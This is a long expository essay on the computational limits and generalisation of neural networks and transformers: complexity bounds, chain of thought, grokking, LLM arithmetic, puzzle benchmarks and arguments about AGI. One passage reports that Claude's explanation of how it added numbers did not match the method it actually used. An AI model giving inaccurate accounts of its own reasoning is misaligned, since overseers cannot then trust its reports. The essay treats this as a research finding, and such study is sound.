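The one-weight network could not square a number, but five hidden ReLU units can approximate the square for inputs between 0 and 1. They replace the curve with five straight segments, and the error is never more than 0.01. Fifty units reduce the maximum error to 0.0001. Above 1, the last segment continues in a straight line, so for an input of 2 the five-unit network gives 2.8 instead of 4.

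The theorem puts no limit on the number of hidden units. If we cut the range of each input into five pieces, ten inputs give nearly 10 million patches. A network that treats each patch separately is a huge table of special cases, but it satisfies the theorem just as well as a compact procedure would.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also point out that the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on finite data will find them. They add that it covers only a fixed function on a bounded set of inputs. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, says that gradient descent usually needs far more weights than it takes to represent the function, because the spare ones help it move off plateaus where the error barely changes.

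### Why one pass is shallow

A transformer can take inputs of different lengths. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. All tokens go through a layer at the same time. The number of layers therefore determines how many steps must happen one after another, and it stays the same however long the input is.

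Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with circuits of simple gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate switches on if more than half of its inputs are on. The number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, and they build on that result in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). Their proof allows the precision of the network's numbers to grow with the logarithm of the input length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a tighter limit for fixed precision, AC⁰, which contains the problems that such circuits can solve without majority gates. Circuits of this kind cannot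 tell whether most of the digits in a long row are 1s.

Suppose someone makes a thousand swaps among five cups, and we have to say where each cup ends up. The obvious method follows the swaps one by one, which takes more steps in a row than a transformer has layers. If the number of swaps can grow without limit, a fixed transformer cannot always answer correctly in one pass, assuming that TC⁰ is as weak as theorists believe, which nobody has proved. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that TC⁰ might contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

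A few more layers also let a network handle many more swaps. It can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so that ten rounds cover 1,024 swaps. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses this tree-like method for every task that, like the cups, requires tracking one of a fixed number of states. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) also shows that logarithmic depth is enough for a reasoning task that no fixed depth can handle in one pass. The limit on a single pass matters most for problems that nobody knows how to break up in this way.

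### How writing steps down lifts the limit

A language model reads back every token it writes, so a chain of thought (intermediate text written before the answer) can serve as both its loop and its memory. In the cups example, the model can write down the new arrangement after each swap, and each pass then has to handle only one swap.

The gain depends on how many tokens the model may write before it answers. For an input of length *n*, the main results are these:

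| Intermediate tokens | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Little more, if anything |
| About *n* | Any task that needs a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the fourth row by having the transformer imitate a Turing machine, with one token for each of the machine's steps. A model can't change text it has already written, so each token records the symbol the machine writes, its move and its new state. When adding 1 to 1011, the tokens would record "0, left, carry" twice and then "1, left, done". To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time the head was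 there. If the head has never been there before, the transformer reads the symbol from the original input.

This shows that suitable weights exist, under some idealised assumptions. Attention must pick out the best-matching tokens exactly, numerical precision must increase as the text grows, and the network must use a slightly unusual form of normalisation (rescaling of its internal numbers). Merrill and Sabharwal also say that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is probably impractical. For a 1,000-token input, *n*² is a million passes and *n*³ is a billion.

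Real transformers use softmax attention, which always gives a little weight to tokens that match badly. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that such transformers can compute anything a Turing machine can. Because softmax attention is good at counting, the proof shows how they can simulate a machine that stores its data in counters instead of on a tape. For arbitrary inputs, the construction also needs information about how far apart tokens are. Without it, the simple language the paper uses to describe these transformers cannot even express a test for palindromes.

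Their proof, as Brösamle and Eckstein point out, needs a number of tokens that grows exponentially with the number of steps in the original computation. Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction needs a number of tokens roughly proportional to the number of steps, and it works with the coarse 16-bit numbers that real models use, for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. But the network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a trillion-step computation needs a network about twice as deep and twice as wide as a million-step computation does.

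They also analysed models that periodically write a summary and discard the rest of the text. The text in view then only has to be about as long as the computation's memory, however long the computation runs. The loop can also work without words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes results in which a transformer that feeds its internal representations back into itself matches deterministic chain of thought with the same number of rounds.

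### A universal computer made from an existing model

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) examines whether gemini-1.5-pro-001, a Google language model already on sale, could do this with its weights unchanged.

Schuurmans and colleagues translated Neary and Woods's universal machine into a simpler system that works on a string of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first. The string behaves like a loop of tape passing under a fixed head. The translation needed 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. They put all the rules into one prompt and gave the model each possible pair of symbols in turn, with random sampling turned off. The model applied every rule correctly. If it gives the same answers every time, it will follow the universal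 machine through a computation of any length.

Most of the memory in this set-up is outside the model. On each call, the model receives only the rules and two symbols, while a simple outer loop stores the string, moves along it and adds the output to the end. The system is universal only if the string can grow without limit, and only 16 of the rules make it longer. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that, with those rules included, even a table that picks each word from the previous three would make the system universal.

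The model could therefore be replaced by a lookup table with 2,027 entries. The result refutes the claim that a next-token predictor cannot be a general-purpose computer, but it is almost no evidence of how intelligent Gemini is. The computer would also be extremely slow. When the string is 100 symbols long, moving the simulated head one cell to the left takes 200 calls to the model, and one cell to the right takes 980,400. Schuurmans and colleagues conjecture that an untrained language model with random weights is almost certainly universal, though they call the idea extreme and have no proof. If they are right, universality is not evidence that a network has learned anything.

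### Expressing, finding and carrying out a procedure

These theorems are about whether some setting of the weights can express a procedure. They don't establish that training will find that setting or that the trained network will carry out the procedure reliably over many steps.

Researchers have proved much less about whether training will find the right weights. Jiang and colleagues prove that an idealised learner, shown all inputs up to some sufficient length, will settle on a transformer that is right at every length. But that learner picks the simplest transformer that fits those inputs, which gradient descent isn't guaranteed to do. Brösamle and Eckstein warn that transformers are hard to train on some tasks whose solutions they can easily express.

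As for carrying out a procedure, small error rates add up quickly. If a model gets each step right with probability 99.9%, and a single mistake ruins the result, then over 1,000 steps its chance of success is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. Over 10,000 steps it is less than one in 20,000. To have a 99% chance of finishing a million steps, the model could afford only about one error per 100 million steps.

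This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Suppose instead that a check catches 99 out of 100 errors and the model redoes those steps. The error rate falls to about one in 100,000, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises to about 99%. Brösamle and Eckstein build a form of correction into their network. All its internal values should be −1, 0 or 1, and extra layers return any value that is off by a quarter or less to its correct value. This stops rounding errors from building up, but the layers would not catch a wrong decision the network had learned to make.

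They also tested how well trained transformers handle long runs, by training small ones to imitate a standard Sudoku program that tries a digit, continues until it hits a contradiction, and then backtracks. One model, which wrote summaries as it worked, was trained only on puzzles that needed up to 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, each of which took between 1 million and 9 million tokens. If fatal errors occurred at a constant rate, this would mean at most about one in 12 million tokens.

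A neural network can thus be reliable over millions of steps, at least in this narrow task. But the experimenters supplied the algorithm and trained the model on its exact steps. Every Sudoku also needs the same amount of memory, which probably helped the model cope with runs hundreds of times longer than any in its training. Six-layer models that kept the whole text did badly on long puzzles, even within the range they had trained on. Adding two layers solved the problem, but increasing numerical precision did not. This fits Brösamle and Eckstein's theory, in which longer jobs need larger networks.

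### Can mathematics model intelligence well enough?

Landgrebe and Smith give a different reason for thinking AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that nobody will ever obtain an adequate model of intelligence. They accept that networks have enough capacity, and they don't claim that the mind is anything more than physical.

Landgrebe and Smith say that human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living organism in a natural and social environment, whose possible behaviour keeps changing. Such systems are non-ergodic, meaning that averages over one history need not match averages over all possible histories. They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all possible outcomes grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. After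 100 rounds, the average is about 131 times the starting sum, while the typical player has about half a percent of it left. Machine learning is guaranteed to work well only when new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. New cases in an open, non-ergodic world don't, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no training data can ever be adequate.

The gamble doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because a two-line program models it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is much simpler than real complex systems. But it shows that non-ergodicity alone doesn't put a process beyond mathematics, so their argument also depends on the claim that real environments have too little lasting regularity for any machine to learn. A method can also work without a statistical guarantee. Someone who used four-digit examples to work out the three rules for adding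 1 would have no such guarantee for numbers with 4,000 digits, but the rules would still work.

The theorems on chain of thought show that a transformer can run every program, but they don't refute Landgrebe and Smith, who disagree with supporters of AGI about whether we can find a program for intelligence. Their argument doesn't support the classifier argument either, because it would also rule out symbolic programs.

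Landgrebe and Smith also discuss a reply from physics, based on David Deutsch's proposal that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system perfectly. The brain is a physical system, so such a computer could simulate it. They answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that the simulation would need the exact laws and starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle, but a much weaker one to AGI, because a machine may not need to copy a system to have the same skill. For example, the three-rule machine adds 1 without any model of a person doing arithmetic.

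Landgrebe and Smith add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. But brains don't predict it perfectly either. Landgrebe and Smith concede that people respond suitably to non-ergodic situations without preparation, which is what they call intelligence. So a finite physical system can cope with such a world without a complete model of it. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show why no machine could do the same, and the world's complexity is not enough of a reason, since people face the same world.

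The last reply Landgrebe and Smith consider is that AI systems keep scoring higher on tests. They answer that many test scores are unreliable, and cite an audit OpenAI published in February 2026 of 138 programming problems from a well-known test, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems and signs that models had seen some solutions in training. Leaked solutions raise a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that models still achieve results, though more modest ones, on tests designed to prevent leaks, and that bad tests cannot prove AGI impossible.

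They predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests because they cannot cope with token sequences missing from their training data. Taken literally, that reason is false, since the Sudoku model never saw a million-token solution in training. They could reply that the rules of Sudoku never change, whereas the world's regularities do. This objection is more plausible, but it is a prediction about how machines will perform in new situations, and mathematics alone can't settle it.

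## Whether training finds general procedures or many local patterns

One way to tell a general procedure from a collection of special cases is by the length of its description. Freeborn (2026) says in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a system memorises if the description of what it has learned grows with the number of examples. It has found a real pattern if a description much shorter than the list of examples still gives reliable predictions. For example, a full table of sums on a clock face with 113 hours has 12,769 entries and needs about 87,000 binary digits, while the rule "add, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" fits on one line. Trained networks can fall anywhere between these extremes.

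Most networks have enough capacity to learn either general procedures or many local patterns. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes training a small network on images of handwritten digits with shuffled labels. The training error still falls, because the network has enough weights to memorise the labels, but nothing it learns helps with new images. The same kind of network does well on new images when the labels are correct.

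### Interpolation and the convex hull

The third premise of the classifier argument is that matching works only for inputs close to the training examples. Critics often express this by saying that networks can interpolate (fill in between known examples) but not extrapolate (go beyond them). *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) examined this claim using an exact definition of the two terms.

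A network interpolates if a new input is inside the convex hull of its training inputs or on the hull's edge, and otherwise it extrapolates. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and also contains the line segment between any two of its own points. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. If the training inputs are the corners of a square at (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2), the network interpolates at (1.5, 1.5) and extrapolates at (2.5, 2).

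With many dimensions, it becomes very hard to land inside the hull. A new point falls outside as soon as it is more extreme than every training point in any single direction, and there are a great many directions. For points drawn at random from a ball with *d* dimensions, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun give the number of training examples *N* needed before a new point is likely to land inside:

*N* = 2^(*d*/2) ÷ *d*

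For 100 dimensions, this is 2⁵⁰ ÷ 100, or about 11 trillion examples.

The true number is much larger. The theorem behind the formula is about roughly how many points we can draw before one of them falls inside the hull of the others. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) instead gives results that apply to a new point. For a ball, the threshold is roughly *d*^((*d* + 1)/2), which is 10¹⁰¹ examples in 100 dimensions. For normally distributed points, it is roughly *e*^(*d*/2), or about 5 × 10²¹. The figures for 100 dimensions are rough because these theorems describe what happens as the number of dimensions grows without limit, but the correction only strengthens the conclusion.

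Balestriero and his co-authors found the same pattern in real images. They also tested a trained network's representations of ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. When they used only 10 of the 512 numbers in each representation, 90% of the new photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, 1% did. Networks label such photographs well, so they concluded that networks practically always extrapolate, and that being outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will get the answer right.

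### Nearness on a curved surface

Chollet replies that the hull is the wrong region to look at. Deep Learning with Python argues that natural data lie on a manifold, a smooth curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Averaging two handwritten digits pixel by pixel usually doesn't produce a digit, but we can gradually bend one digit into another so that every stage still looks like handwriting. Chollet uses "interpolation" to mean this kind of movement along the surface.

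Suppose all inputs lie on the curve *y* = *x*², and the training examples are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Their hull is the straight line segment between them. The new input (0.5, 0.25) is not on that segment, so it counts as extrapolation by the hull definition. But it lies between the two examples on the curve.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) looked for such a surface in small image classifiers. The classifiers' last hidden layer produced 128 numbers for each image. He trained a second network to compress these numbers and restore them, and found that four or eight were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. In this compressed space, most new images did fall inside the hull of the training images.

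He also found that a new image's distance from the training images predicts success better than the hull does. The network was more likely to label closer images correctly, and this effect was stronger in the better networks. The better networks did better because they arranged the images in a way that made more use of nearness, not because they were better at extrapolating. This is good evidence for Chollet's view, though it comes only from small networks and two simple collections of images.

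Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, since most predictions are outside the convex hull but close to the manifold. He expects networks to do badly on inputs off the manifold. This settles the dispute over definitions and leaves the more useful question of how a network represents its inputs, because training shapes the space in which we measure nearness. If a network represents its inputs by the quantities that matter for the task, an input that looks very unfamiliar may still be close to a training example.

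More training data from the same range doesn't necessarily help a network outside it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes ReLU networks fitted to *x*² for inputs from −3 to 3. Extra examples reduced the error inside that range almost tenfold by improving where the network's line bends, but beyond the range the last piece still continued in a straight line, as in the five-unit network that approximated the square. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for why networks that write short programs did well where training examples were dense and badly further out.

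Other networks extrapolate better. *Into the danger zone* (2026) notes that networks for scientific computing often work much further from their training data than pessimistic guarantees imply. It links this to the target function's smoothness, and shows that if the function gets smoother in its later input variables, extrapolation can remain stable over increasingly large regions.

An old test by Gary Marcus, which Freeborn retells, shows why smoothness isn't always enough. Marcus trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones. It copied other even numbers correctly and failed on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the network had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. A person would readily copy 1111, but the training examples fit both the rule "copy every digit" and the rule "copy everything except the last digit, then write 0". To get the odd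 numbers right, a learner needs some preference for the simpler rule.

### A network that adds on a circle

Gradient descent sometimes favors a general procedure over many local patterns. The best-understood case comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which studied small transformers trained on addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, where the count returns to 0 after 112.

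There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes a typical version of the experiment, in which researchers train the network on a random 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and test it on the other 8,939. At first the network memorises the training pairs, so it gets them right but does badly on the rest. If training continues long enough, its accuracy on the unseen pairs suddenly rises to almost 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

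Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network was computing by the end of training. A 12-hour clock illustrates the network's method. On it, 9 + 7 makes 16, which is 4 o'clock, and each hour is 30 degrees.

First, the network turns each number into an angle, so 9 becomes 270° and 7 becomes 210°. It stores each angle as its cosine and sine, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, −0.5) for 7.

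Next, it adds the two angles, using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 120°, which is 4 o'clock. The two angles add up to 480°, but a full turn of 360° doesn't change the cosine or sine, so the network needs no separate step to restart the count. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with placing numbers along a line, as on a slide rule, where the sum would run off the end.

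Finally, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The answer 4 scores 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, so the network does the same sum on several clocks that run at different speeds. Suppose a second clock moves 150° for each hour. On that clock, 3 and 5 score −0.87. When we add the two clocks' scores, 4 gets 2 and no other answer gets more than 1. With 113 numbers, neighbours are only about 3° apart, and the main network in the study used five speeds. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by removing particular speeds from the calculation and checking the effect on the answers.

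This procedure is general by Freeborn's measure, because one short description covers all 12,769 pairs. It also works outside the hull of the training pairs. Each number enters the network as a separate symbol with its own dimension, so every pair is a corner of the input space and no unseen pair can lie inside the hull of the others. According to the second premise of the classifier argument, a network only matches new inputs to patterns formed in training. The clock network is a counterexample if that premise is meant to apply to every network.

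But this network handles only the numbers from 0 to 112, each of which appears in some training pair. It has no way to receive 114 as an input. A person who understands clock addition could switch to a 200-hour clock straight away, whereas this network would need new training.

The change from memorising to computing is also more gradual than it looks. Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases: the network memorises the answers, the parts that do the rotations grow while the memorised answers still interfere, and training then removes the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the parts responsible for grokking appear before the sharp improvement on unseen pairs.

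*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers a reason why the network ends up using the rule. Training in these experiments includes weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, so the network tends to keep whichever method gives confident answers with the smallest weights. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, but the size the rule needs doesn't depend on the number of examples. This also explains why a network with too few training pairs goes on memorising. Gradient descent can thus favour general rules under the right conditions, but ordinary training may not provide them.

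Networks don't always learn the same method for the same sums. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work in which some networks learned a method nicknamed "pizza" instead of the one nicknamed "clock", and some ran several methods in parallel.

Multiplication modulo a prime number looked much messier, and researchers suspected that networks used a less orderly method for it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that the mess came from the researchers' choice of mathematical tool. For example, when we divide the powers of 3, from the first to the sixth, by 7, the remainders are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Modulo 7, then, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply them, we add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5, the same remainder we get when we divide 12 by 7. The network had learned to turn multiplication into addition in this way and then use rotations.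 A network that seems to have learned many local patterns may therefore have learned a general procedure that nobody has yet recognised.

### How language models do sums

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and they seem to do it by combining many simple patterns rather than following one general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied several openly available models, including Meta's Llama 3, as they answered simple sums. They changed the activity of individual units to see which ones affected the answers. Each important unit responded to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range or a result with a certain ending, and made answers that fitted the pattern more likely, but none did the whole sum.

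For 47 + 38, for instance, one unit might boost answers from 80 to 89 and another might boost answers that end in 5, so only 85 gets a boost from both. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They found that such units together explained most of the models' accuracy, even early in training.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe some of the same models differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, a line that winds round as it rises, and add them with a version of the clock method. The two descriptions may be partly compatible, since a unit that responds to every number ending in 5 is what we would expect to find in one small part of a clock with ten hours. Neither study explains all of the models' answers, so it is still unclear how much of this arithmetic uses a single method.

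Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces two main paths through the network when Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the answer. The other handles only the last digits, using a stored fact that 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, then 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

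When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the columns and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from human text, separately from the method it used. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of whether it follows a general procedure.

Claude's method is much more compact than a table of sums, because there are 100 combinations of last digits but 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. The researchers also found the same last-digit units active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a list of journal volumes where the next item was a year. A table tied to one way of asking the question would not apply to such text.

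However, the method does not extend easily to long numbers. The rough path has to be right to within about ten, which is easy for 36 + 59 but very hard for two twenty-digit numbers. The school method works for any length because each column depends only on two digits and a carry, which gives 200 possible cases. A language model can follow it by writing out one column at a time, so the same model may use local patterns when it answers at once and a general procedure when it writes out its work. Testing the model with and without written steps on sums much longer than those in its training would show the difference.

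### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can make excellent predictions without learning the law that produced its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), trained a transformer on the positions of planets in a very large number of simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted each planet's next position very accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data.

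All the simulated orbits followed from Newton's law of gravity:

force = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned this law should need only a little extra training to predict forces in addition to positions. They trained their network on some examples of forces, but its predictions were poor. They then ran those predictions through a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers. Instead of Newton's law, the program produced complicated formulas that made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The program did recover the law from the predictions of a comparison method that was given the true masses and positions.

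Johannes Kepler's work helps explain the network's success. He described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a handful of positions is enough to determine an ellipse and therefore the rest of the path. Freeborn uses this history to argue that understanding comes in degrees. He ranks Newton above Kepler, and Kepler above Tycho Brahe, who had excellent tables of positions.

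On that scale, the experiment shows that the network is not at Newton's level, but not whether it is closer to Brahe or to Kepler. It might have a compact rule for ellipses. The formulas changed between samples, though, which suggests a patchwork of local patterns, at least for forces. One objection is that nothing in the original training required forces, so the network might contain what it needs in a form that a little extra training cannot reach. This is possible, but a general law is useful mainly because it carries over to related questions, and this network's knowledge did not.

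Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on the board game Othello. These networks tended to treat two positions as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces were in different places. That makes sense for a network trained to predict legal moves, but it would be a poor basis for answering other questions about the board.

### Changed questions and longer puzzles

The largest language models are too complicated for anyone to read their full procedures from the weights, so researchers mostly test their behaviour. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in 100 school word problems. Someone who knows how to solve such a problem should do equally well on every version. Most models they tested scored somewhat lower on the new versions, although the best models' scores hardly changed.

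Adding irrelevant information lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Accuracy on problems of this sort fell by up to 65 percentage points for the weakest models and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to write a long chain of thought. A model that has learned to turn each number in a text into a step of arithmetic would make this mistake. The study shows that the models' method was fragile. But school pupils also fall for such tricks, and the study did not measure how often, so we can't use it to compare the models with people.

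In a second, much better known Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models trained to write long chains of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles with adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a disc on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

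The models did well on small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs and almost never with ten. Two other findings seemed to suggest that the models had no general procedure. The models wrote shorter chains of thought near the point of failure, although they had room for longer ones, and they failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution method.

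The number of moves grows so fast, however, that a steep fall in accuracy is ambiguous. This table supposes that a model writes ten tokens for each move and gets each move right with probability 99.9%:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically none |

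A system that had learned the right procedure but made one slip in a thousand moves would also usually succeed with five discs and almost always fail with twelve. A person who knows the method would probably make a mistake too in the 1,023 moves that ten discs require.

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude as a co-author and later said he wrote it partly as a joke. Its first objection is that the models could not write answers longer than their output limits. This is right for 15 discs, where the list of moves exceeds Claude's limit of 64,000 tokens. For ten discs, the list takes up only about a sixth of that limit, so the objection fails unless the chain of thought used up the rest.

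The second objection concerns a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen is right that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and that Apple's researchers counted the models' answers as failures anyway, so those scores are worthless. But the models had already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

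Lawsen also asked models to write a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, instead of listing the moves, and their programs were correct. The models could therefore state the procedure, but they may have remembered the program, since it appears in many textbooks.

The model's failure on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves is the strongest evidence in the dispute that training produces a patchwork of local patterns. The same model could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, so the length of the solution can't explain the failure. Apple's researchers suggested that the river puzzle is much rarer in training text. If success depends more on how familiar a puzzle is than on how many steps it takes, the model probably doesn't have a general method for searching through moves.

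Later experiments separated some of these explanations. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let a model solve the tower in stages, so that no single answer was too long. It still ran into trouble at around eight discs, so output limits were not the only problem. On solvable versions of the river puzzle, the model succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles of that size have a simple solution because they need a boat for at least four people. Two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the same two trips can repeat until everyone is across. Still, the model had to find this pattern and keep to it over a long solution, which a collection of memorised answers could not do.

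Meyerson and colleagues went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to complete a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received the current position and the rule for choosing a move, and returned a single move. Each move was decided by a vote among several calls. The result shows that a model can apply a given rule a million times if something else prevents mistakes from accumulating. It doesn't show that the model could have devised a solution, because the researchers supplied the procedure, the memory and the error correction.

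These experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little about newer models from the exact problem sizes at which the older ones failed. The comparison between the tower and the river puzzle will stay useful for longer, because anyone can repeat it with a new model and a short but unfamiliar puzzle.

### Whether a patchwork could be enough

In Freeborn's view, neural networks typically learn real regularities, but as many fragments that each work locally, with few general principles connecting them. He calls this "fractured understanding". The evidence from language models mostly fits this description. Whether fractured understanding rules out general intelligence depends on how general intelligence is defined.

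If general intelligence means doing most paid work, whether a system built from local patterns can achieve it depends on how much of that work the patterns cover. Suppose each job has 50 steps. A system that can handle 99% of the steps that come up will get through about 61% of jobs without meeting a gap, and one that can handle 99.99% will get through 99.5%. More training data can fill gaps, and a system that detects a gap can ask for help or look something up. For work that changes slowly, a large enough set of patterns could be as good as a general procedure. For work that constantly produces new kinds of problem, the last gaps would be the hardest to fill, since there would be few examples of them to train on.

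Fragments also become more powerful if the system can combine them. A thousand fragments that work in any order give a million sequences of two and a billion sequences of three. Claude's way of adding is a small example, since it combines a rough estimate with the last digit, and neither is an answer on its own. The important question is whether training also produces a general way of choosing and combining fragments in situations outside the training data. If it does, being a patchwork would not limit the system much. The clock network shows that training can find a general rule for one narrow task, but nobody has yet shown that it can find one for choosing among thousands of fragments.

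If general intelligence means learning efficiently, a patchwork is a much more serious handicap. Each new fragment needs its own examples, whereas the clock network's rule let it solve the 70% of sums it had no examples of. People also rely on fragments, such as memorized multiplication tables, but someone who forgets 7 × 8 can add up seven eights. This ability to fall back on a more basic method is part of why people can learn new tasks from so few examples. A language model can do something similar by writing out its steps or running a program, provided it does so when its quick answer would be wrong.

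Deutsch's definition, which requires new explanations, is the hardest for a patchwork to meet. The orbit network could replace an astronomer's tables, but its predictions would not lead anyone to the idea that the same force holds the Moon in orbit and makes an apple fall.

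## Whether networks can handle tasks unlike their training

To test whether a network can cope with new situations, researchers need tasks nobody has prepared it for. Exam questions and programming exercises are poor tests because the training text contains thousands like them. Secret puzzles and unsolved mathematical problems are better. The best-known secret puzzles are in François Chollet's ARC series, which he based on a definition of intelligence.

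### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. Prior knowledge is what the learner has before it starts on a task, whether it comes from evolution or from a programmer. Experience is the practice it then gets. Chollet states the definition in the mathematics of information, but a simplified version is:

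intelligence = the average, over many tasks, of (skill reached × how much the task differs from the practice) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two learners take up a new board game, and both end up winning 80% of their games against the same opponent. Both start with 10 units of useful prior knowledge. The first learner needs 30 units of experience to get there and the second needs 3,990. If we set the difference between task and practice at 1 for both:

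first learner: 0.8 × 1 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.02

second learner: 0.8 × 1 ÷ (10 + 3,990) = 0.0002

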